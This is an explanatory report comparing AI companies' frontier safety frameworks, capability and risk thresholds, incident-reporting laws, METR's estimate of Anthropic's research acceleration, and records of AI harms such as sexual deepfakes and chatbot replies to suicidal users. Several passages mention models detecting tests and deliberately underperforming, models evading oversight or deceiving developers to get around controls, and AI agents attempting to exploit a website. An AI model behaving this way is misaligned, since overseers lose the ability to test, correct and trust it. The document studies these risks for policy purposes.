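The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is rated High if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier to follow, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented one. Severe harm, as defined earlier, means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

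*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework after its model Astra came near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. The company was still using the old framework on 1 September, when it gave Astra its first Critical rating (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

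OpenAI has since moved some of its attention from release to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company said it aspired to make this documentation a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, and that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November with protections for research, internal use and public release. The 2025 definitions of High and Critical remain the ones to compare with other companies' thresholds until OpenAI revises them.

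#### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). The framework defines five critical capability levels. Three concern misuse involving weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two concern the acceleration and the full automation of AI research.

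The April edition also introduced tracked capability levels for dangers that are significant but less than severe. One covers weapons, as in the table, and the other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out" them significantly undermining human control. Staff must assess the residual risk of any model at a tracked or critical level, and must add a safety case if the level is critical.

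In the same edition, Google raised the recommended security for models at the three critical misuse levels, to guard better against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It decided against recommending even tighter security for cyberattacks because it expects automated defence to reduce the harm from a stolen model, and because tighter security would slow innovation. The tier's safeguards thus depend on a judgement about the benefits and drawbacks of security as well as on what the model can do.

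### What the other companies do

METR's 2025 survey found many common elements in the policies of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds. Other common elements include protecting model weights, limiting dangerous uses after release, trying to elicit a model's full capabilities, and setting times for evaluation. Policies also commonly describe when the company would halt deployment or development, who is accountable, and how the company will update its rules. The dangers they mention most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

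The shared vocabulary makes the policies look more alike than they are. Two companies can both promise to halt development but set very different conditions for doing so. The survey also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so it describes the company's older, firmer commitment to pause.

### When testers can't rule a threshold out

In October 2026 Google concluded that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached critical levels. The evidence no longer supported a confident claim that Argon was below those levels, but it did not show that Argon had reached them.

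Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat modelling for weapons, assessments against the critical and tracked levels, additional fixed tests, and testing by outsiders. It also considers whether the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. A low score is hard to interpret if the model might have done so, and adding more questions of the same kind would not resolve that doubt.

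The company could be more definite about AI research, where it can observe its own staff at work. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but it found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole. Nobody has comparable observations of novices making biological weapons, and a good safety programme would prevent there being any cases to observe.

On 30 September, Google withheld Argon from the public for the time being and gave only limited access to the model, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting access is a middle option between releasing a model to everyone and shelving it. It lowers exposure even if the company does not yet know what the model can do, which makes it a reasonable response to an inconclusive test.

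Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". If a model reaches an alert threshold, but staff judge that the risk is still acceptable and that the model is far from the critical level, they may move the threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets the people whose model reached the threshold change it.

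Anthropic changed its policy in a similar way over several versions. In 2023 it planned to use tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. In March 2025 it gave up defining the tests for each new safety level ahead of time, because it had found that capabilities do not fall neatly into levels as they emerge. The current policy calls for strong arguments and does not specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

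When Anthropic announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected (quoted in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*). It gave the example of biology, where its models now passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

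So the quick tests can inform a release but cannot settle the question, and results from the trials that might settle it come late. Better testing would narrow this gap, for instance if testers started laboratory studies earlier or repeated them on a regular schedule. But a company that releases a new model every few months will still have to make some decisions before the best evidence is available.

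### Why companies start from capability

Despite these difficulties, companies have good reasons to begin with capability. Testing it can give a warning before any harm occurs, and it is easier to test than the behaviour of unknown attackers. Two teams can give a model the same task, compare results and debate why they differ, which they can't do for the number of people who will try to make a pathogen next year. Because the threshold comes from a threat model, a positive result also gives the company some idea of what to guard. For example, if the danger is that a novice will get help with a particular laboratory step, the company can concentrate its safeguards on that step.

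I think most assessors would agree that the best argument for capability thresholds concerns models that are clearly below them. A model that cannot help with a biological weapon adds almost no risk of this kind, however many people use it and however weak its safeguards are. The assessor therefore doesn't need to know anything about exposure, so Google can clear such a model without studying its deployment.

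Capability thresholds worked best for clearing weak models, but companies now need them most for strong ones. As AI improves, fewer models fall clearly below the threshold. Once a model might be above it, the risk also depends on the number of attackers and the quality of the safeguards, which a capability test does little to measure.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. This would base those decisions mainly on capabilities that companies can test, but it requires someone to say how much risk is tolerable, which companies have been reluctant to do.

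### Capability is only a proxy for risk

The main objection to capability thresholds is that harm also depends on exposure and safeguards. If a hypothetical model raised a novice's chance of successfully making and using a biological weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, for example, the expected harm could still depend heavily on how many novices had access to the model and how well its safeguards worked.

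| Situation | Serious attempts per year | Share of attackers whom the model helps | Additional expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attackers, no safeguards | 20 | all | 0.18 |
| Few attackers, no safeguards | 2 | all | 0.018 |
| Many attackers, strong safeguards | 20 | 1 in 10 | 0.018 |

For each attacker the model helps, the chance of success rises from 0.001 to 0.01, an increase of 0.009. With 20 such attackers, this adds 0.18 attacks a year, or about one every five and a half years. With only two attackers, or with safeguards that deny help to nine out of ten, it adds about one every 55 years. A perfect capability test would give the same result in all three situations.

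Real tests measure capability imperfectly, and capability is itself only a proxy for risk. Ho and Berg make this point about companies' bioweapons tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A test overstates the danger if a model answers virology questions well but is of little use to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive. It understates the danger if testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or if an attacker combines the model with tools the testers did not try.

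Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that reaching a threshold only triggers a closer assessment. Google's process supports this reply because, after a model reaches a misuse threshold, assessors consider the safeguards, the scale of the release, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. The proxy objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that bases the release decision on the tier alone than against one that uses the tier to start an investigation.

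But after the fuller assessment, a company still has to decide how much risk to accept, and the published policies are vague about this. Neither Google nor Anthropic gives a figure. Google requires residual risk to be at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

### Low grades on risk tolerance

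*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) found that this vagueness was nearly universal. It graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

The twelve companies generally failed to define a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a limit on the probability and size of the harm they would accept. They also generally failed to specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks they had not thought of. A company that adopted the best practices in use among the twelve could reach only 52%.

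The grades measure what companies put in writing, and a company might manage risk better or worse than its document suggests. The grades also predate Anthropic's version 3 and Google's version 3.1, which added detail about risk assessment but no numerical tolerance for biological harm.

Putting a number on the risk of biological weapons would make disagreements easier to find, though a company could fairly object that any such number would be a guess. Nobody knows how many people would make a serious attempt, and a figure such as 0.18 attacks a year looks far more precise than the evidence behind it. Suppose a company said it would accept no more than 0.02 additional attacks a year. In the invented example, if it expected 20 serious attempts a year, it could release the model with strong safeguards but not without them. An outsider who thought that safeguards would stop only half of the attackers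 could then dispute the company's assumption about how well they work. Stopping half would leave an expected 0.09 additional attacks a year, more than four times the limit.

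## Where do company policies and laws already use harm or other effects?

The limit of 0.02 additional attacks a year in the bioweapons example is a risk threshold. Companies have generally not published such limits, but their policies and several laws refer to harm in other ways. Some rules concern harm a model might cause, and others require a company to tell the authorities about harm that has happened. Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of the rules described here automatically moves a model to a higher tier because it has hurt people.

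### Limits on estimated risk

Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk threshold can define harm as a number of deaths, a sum of money or an event, such as someone acquiring a biological weapon. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these thresholds, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

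A company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk whether or not it names a figure. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance has practical benefits. Managers who have done so will find it harder to decide afterwards that a high risk estimate is acceptable, and they must act when an estimate exceeds the limit. A common limit also helps a company divide its safety budget consistently between different dangers, and it doesn't tie the company to particular safeguards that may turn out to be wrong.

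Koessler and colleagues also see drawbacks. AI risks are hard to estimate reliably, and a limit may tempt companies to produce low estimates. Someone also has to choose the limit, which means deciding how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that choice.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company first sets a limit on the risk of a particular harm, then maps the steps by which a model could lead to that harm, and finally looks for the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate.

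The invented bioweapons example shows how this would work. If 20 people a year make a serious attempt and the limit is 0.02 additional attacks, an unguarded model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.02 ÷ 20, or 0.1 percentage points. If safeguards deny help to nine in ten attackers, the permitted increase is ten times larger, or 1 percentage point. Testers could then look for tasks that indicate that much help. But if 200 people a year try, the permitted increase for the unguarded model is only 0.01 percentage points, and a company that assumed 20 has set its capability threshold far too high.

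An error of that size is quite possible, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates improved. Recorded harm could help improve those estimates, since historical data is one source for estimating likelihood. A record of frauds or attempted attacks would then affect a model's tier indirectly, by changing the risk estimate compared with the limit.

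Governments and companies allowed for this approach at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Most of the policies that METR later surveyed used capability.

### Harm in company policies

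The catastrophic outcomes in Meta's February 2025 framework include the spread of weapons and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. A model belongs in the critical tier if it would uniquely enable one of the scenarios leading to such an outcome, and in the high tier if it would help significantly but not enough to make the scenario possible.

Fraud losses alone would not determine a model's tier under these definitions. If criminals stole a billion dollars with the help of a Meta model, assessors would still have to decide whether the model made the fraud possible or whether the criminals could have committed it with other tools. That question is sensible when deciding whether to withhold a model, but less useful when deciding whether an app needs better fraud protection, because a company can often prevent harm that its product did not uniquely enable.

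xAI, the company that makes Grok, put numbers on the harm in its risk management framework of August 2025. It paid particular attention to requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. These figures describe the events that xAI wanted to prevent. Its criterion for releasing a model was a test result: the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

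The test result is hard to relate to the harm figures. If a model answers 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and one answer may be of little use. Even so, a low answer rate does not by itself establish a low risk of 100 deaths.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended in 2025 that companies and governments set thresholds for intolerable risk with a margin of safety, so that they act before a model's risk becomes intolerable. Their recommendations covered discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. This range is closer to the harms people already experience from AI, but the thresholds are still meant to prevent intolerable outcomes rather than to rate a model by the damage it has caused.

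### What the laws require after harm occurs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident, and the model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A billion dollars lost in separate small frauds would probably fall outside the definition, as would Grok's sexualised images.

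California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but companies choose the capability thresholds and any tiers.

Actual harm matters under a different part of the law, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. A single injury can be enough to require a report if it results from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model. Developers must also report some near misses in which nobody is injured. These are cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

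A report to the state does not put the model in a higher tier. The developer's framework must cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents, so the company could include a rule that raises the model's tier after an incident, but the law doesn't require such a rule.

New York's RAISE Act, which was enacted in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers less time to report an incident but, like California's, lets them set the tiers.

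The EU has its own legal tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Besides using the compute threshold described earlier, the European Commission can place a model in this tier based on other criteria, including the model's capabilities and how widely people use it. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The criteria don't include past harm, but exposure can be a reason for stricter rules, which is unusual among the policies and laws discussed here.

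Providers of models in this tier must track and report serious incidents. Under the Act, these include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the definition could plausibly cover some abusive images that California's law would not.

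A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Companies that sign it define their own systemic risk tiers. These tiers must refer to capabilities, but may also use risk estimates or a model's behavioral tendencies. A company may have to review its earlier assessment after a serious incident. A later section considers how this could form part of a combined rule.

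| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Effect on the model's tier |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | None required |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None automatic, but may lead to a review |

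These duties give governments information they would otherwise lack. How much governments learn depends on whether companies notice incidents and report them fully, since developers never learn of many harms.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold that real-world events can trigger, outside any test. It applies to AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. The policy covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It fears that faster AI research would bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

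The threshold can be met in two ways. The first depends on capability and requires that Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second depends on the pace of progress and has two conditions.

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the earlier rate. The new rate must be double what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
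2. It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company progressing at double speed would make that gain in one year.

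If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That means fitting three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3) into one year. Researchers' productivity must more than triple, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress without extra computing power takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

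Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, and make its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. It also plans to publish reports on this work and have at least one independent expert review them. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include safeguards against malicious insiders, even a company's chief executive.

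### How METR estimated the pace

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to find out how much faster Anthropic's research had become. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

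METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic adapted the index from one by the research group Epoch AI, and METR compared how steeply the score rose before and after October 2025.

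| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out choices such as which models to include. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

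METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may look too slow in its own data, which would exaggerate the later increase, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider relying on public releases would have had weaker evidence of the effect.

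The pace was easier to measure than to explain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel. People may also misjudge how much faster they are working.

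Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since faster AI research is the danger in question, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

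### From "not yet" to a declaration

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility, which later became important, that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it.

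The next risk report, in August, covered models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

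On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came 113 days after the date the risk report covered, and by then Anthropic had newer models. The Weather Service took slightly less time to give the Enderlin tornado its final rating.

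Anthropic's position changed within days. It had written in its prospectus for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

METR's public figures don't quite establish this. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's test also requires double the fastest sustained pace before AI gave significant help. If that fastest pace was 20% above METR's baseline, then 1.9 times the baseline would be only about 1.6 times the fastest pace. But the second condition requires only that AI's contribution be plausible, and METR's guess of 80% comfortably supports that. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no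 obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report assessed a single model and the declaration was about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

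The difference could still affect what Anthropic has to do. The policy requires a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet. Anthropic also has a separate plan for outside review of its reports, which does apply once the company meets the threshold. Following that plan for the next report would avoid the problem.

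### An effect without damage

Faster research is an effect of AI, but it isn't damage in the way an injury is. A benchmark score that rises twice as fast doesn't hurt anyone, and quicker progress could also bring better medicines or stronger defences against attack. Anthropic treats the acceleration as a warning because of what might follow, so its threshold isn't based on damage, even though it can depend on observation.

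Like a damage record, the overall pace of progress reflects what happens when people use the models. A coding test can show that a model writes good software, but not whether a research team makes faster progress with it. Staff may spend the time they save checking the model's work or waiting for computing power to run their experiments. The overall pace of progress takes these delays into account.

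It also has the problems of a damage record, even though the conditions for measurement are unusually good. Anthropic keeps detailed records of its own research and gave METR access to many of them, but METR's estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it could only guess at AI's share. Working out how much of a rise in losses a particular model had caused would usually be harder for harms such as cybercrime, where victims hold much of the evidence and criminals use many tools.

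The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, which avoids some of the delay of waiting for an effect. Anthropic says a test based only on observations of current models would not have led to the November declaration. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the evidence behind it, and Anthropic has kept much of the evidence for this one private.

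## What damage from AI has been recorded, and would capability tests have predicted it?

Anthropic could use its own records to see how AI had changed the pace of its research, but nobody has such complete records of the harm AI does to the public. Outsiders rely mostly on databases of news reports, along with some police statistics and whatever companies choose to publish.

### Who keeps the records

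The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Most submissions come from a small group. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors.

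The database's numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents added between May and July. Atherton's earlier roundup reported 108 added between November and January.

| Type of incident | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| AI errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
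| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find entries for its AI incident monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify an event as an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, or as a hazard if it could plausibly do so.

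Around 10 November the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, up from about 17,629 on the OECD's site in mid-September. Many are hazards, which involve no harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked earlier in the year, 5,312 of 14,530 entries were hazards. Recent ones include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

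The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. The initiative found that about half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video, and that the share linked to fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Its *AI Incident Tracker* puts 3% of incidents in the category of uses that the EU's AI Act prohibits and 35% in the Act's high-risk category, but these legal categories don't measure how badly anyone was hurt.

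The tracker also rates the severity of harm, which even experts find difficult. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ten incidents is a small sample, but agreement this low is a reason to be cautious about any total by severity.

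AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the news. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic gave data on 793 "threat actors" to Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches. These were people or groups that Anthropic had confirmed were breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median one sought help with about 15 hacking techniques. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), such figures depend on how much the company invests in detection and include harm it prevented. A rise could mean more misuse or better detection.

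Companies say much less about harm that has already happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies listed in the United States must make to investors. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents. These filings are an imperfect test of openness, since they only have to cover what matters to investors, but they are among the few public documents in which companies must describe the risks of their AI.

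### Why a count of incidents doesn't measure harm

A count of incidents can rise because journalists or editors are looking harder. At least 14 of the 25 political entries in the table concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton recorded incidents that the international press had largely missed, but warns that they don't show that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI misinformation.

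Duplicates also distort the totals. The OECD's software groups articles over four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can be counted as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the OECD's records with two other databases and found 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016, about half the OECD's headline total.

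The opposite error occurs when one entry covers thousands of people. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 12 matching entries for 2025, but they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

A technology can look more dangerous as its use grows, even if it is becoming safer. US regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance these vehicles drove rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, which means reported crashes per mile fell by about 40%.

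Many records can't be used to rate a particular model because they don't identify one. Most of the scam titles in Atherton's list describe deepfakes (fake images, voices or videos made with AI) without naming the tool that produced them. Even specialists may be unable to identify the model. In October, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI didn't name the models in its account because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

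The largest omission is probably harm that nobody notices or connects with AI. For a harm to enter a database, someone has to detect it, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge it relevant. If half the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only 1 in 64 would appear. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply to an American user to pass easily, but say that a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people for their postcode might go unreported for years.

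These problems make the databases a poor measure of how much harm AI does, but they still show that particular kinds of harm occur. Three of those kinds have better evidence of scale, so it is possible to ask whether a capability test would have given any warning.

### Sexual deepfakes

The best-measured case is the millions of sexualised images Grok generated around New Year 2026, but people had already been using AI to make such images. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups.

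*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children. Sexualisation was the most common type of harm to individual children, with 316 cases, and sexual exploitation accounted for another 131. The team then classified each incident by the failure most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| How an organisation designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 |
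| Misuse | 297 |
| The model's own behaviour or reliability | 196 |
| Handling of private data | 59 |

Coders agreed only moderately on these labels, so the exact split is uncertain. They also labelled only the most direct failure in each case, so the labels don't show when several things went wrong. But even after a generous correction for both problems, the model itself would be the main failure in a minority of cases.

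None of the Anthropic, OpenAI or Google thresholds described earlier would have flagged these images. If a company made the ability to alter photographs a threshold, nearly every image generator would cross it, so the result would not distinguish Grok from its competitors. Asking the finished product to undress a person in a photograph would have been a more useful test, because it would have checked Grok's safeguards.

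The EU has since banned nudification apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It was part of a package of amendments to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

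Past harm gave lawmakers a reason to ban this use of AI, but the ban isn't a damage-based threshold, because regulators can apply it to a new app before it hurts anyone. They also don't have to show that the app's model is unusually capable. The ban took effect three years after the images in Almendralejo and more than ten months after X restricted Grok, too late to protect the first victims.

### Harm to vulnerable chatbot users

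In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by that December, so the same percentage would mean almost 1.3 million people a week. Most of these people were presumably distressed before they started the conversations, and the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress.

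Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots responded badly. They assumed that the 0.15% applied to American users of every major chatbot, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate the share of undesirable replies. This was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated it.

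| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesirable replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with undesirable replies | 60% | 33% |

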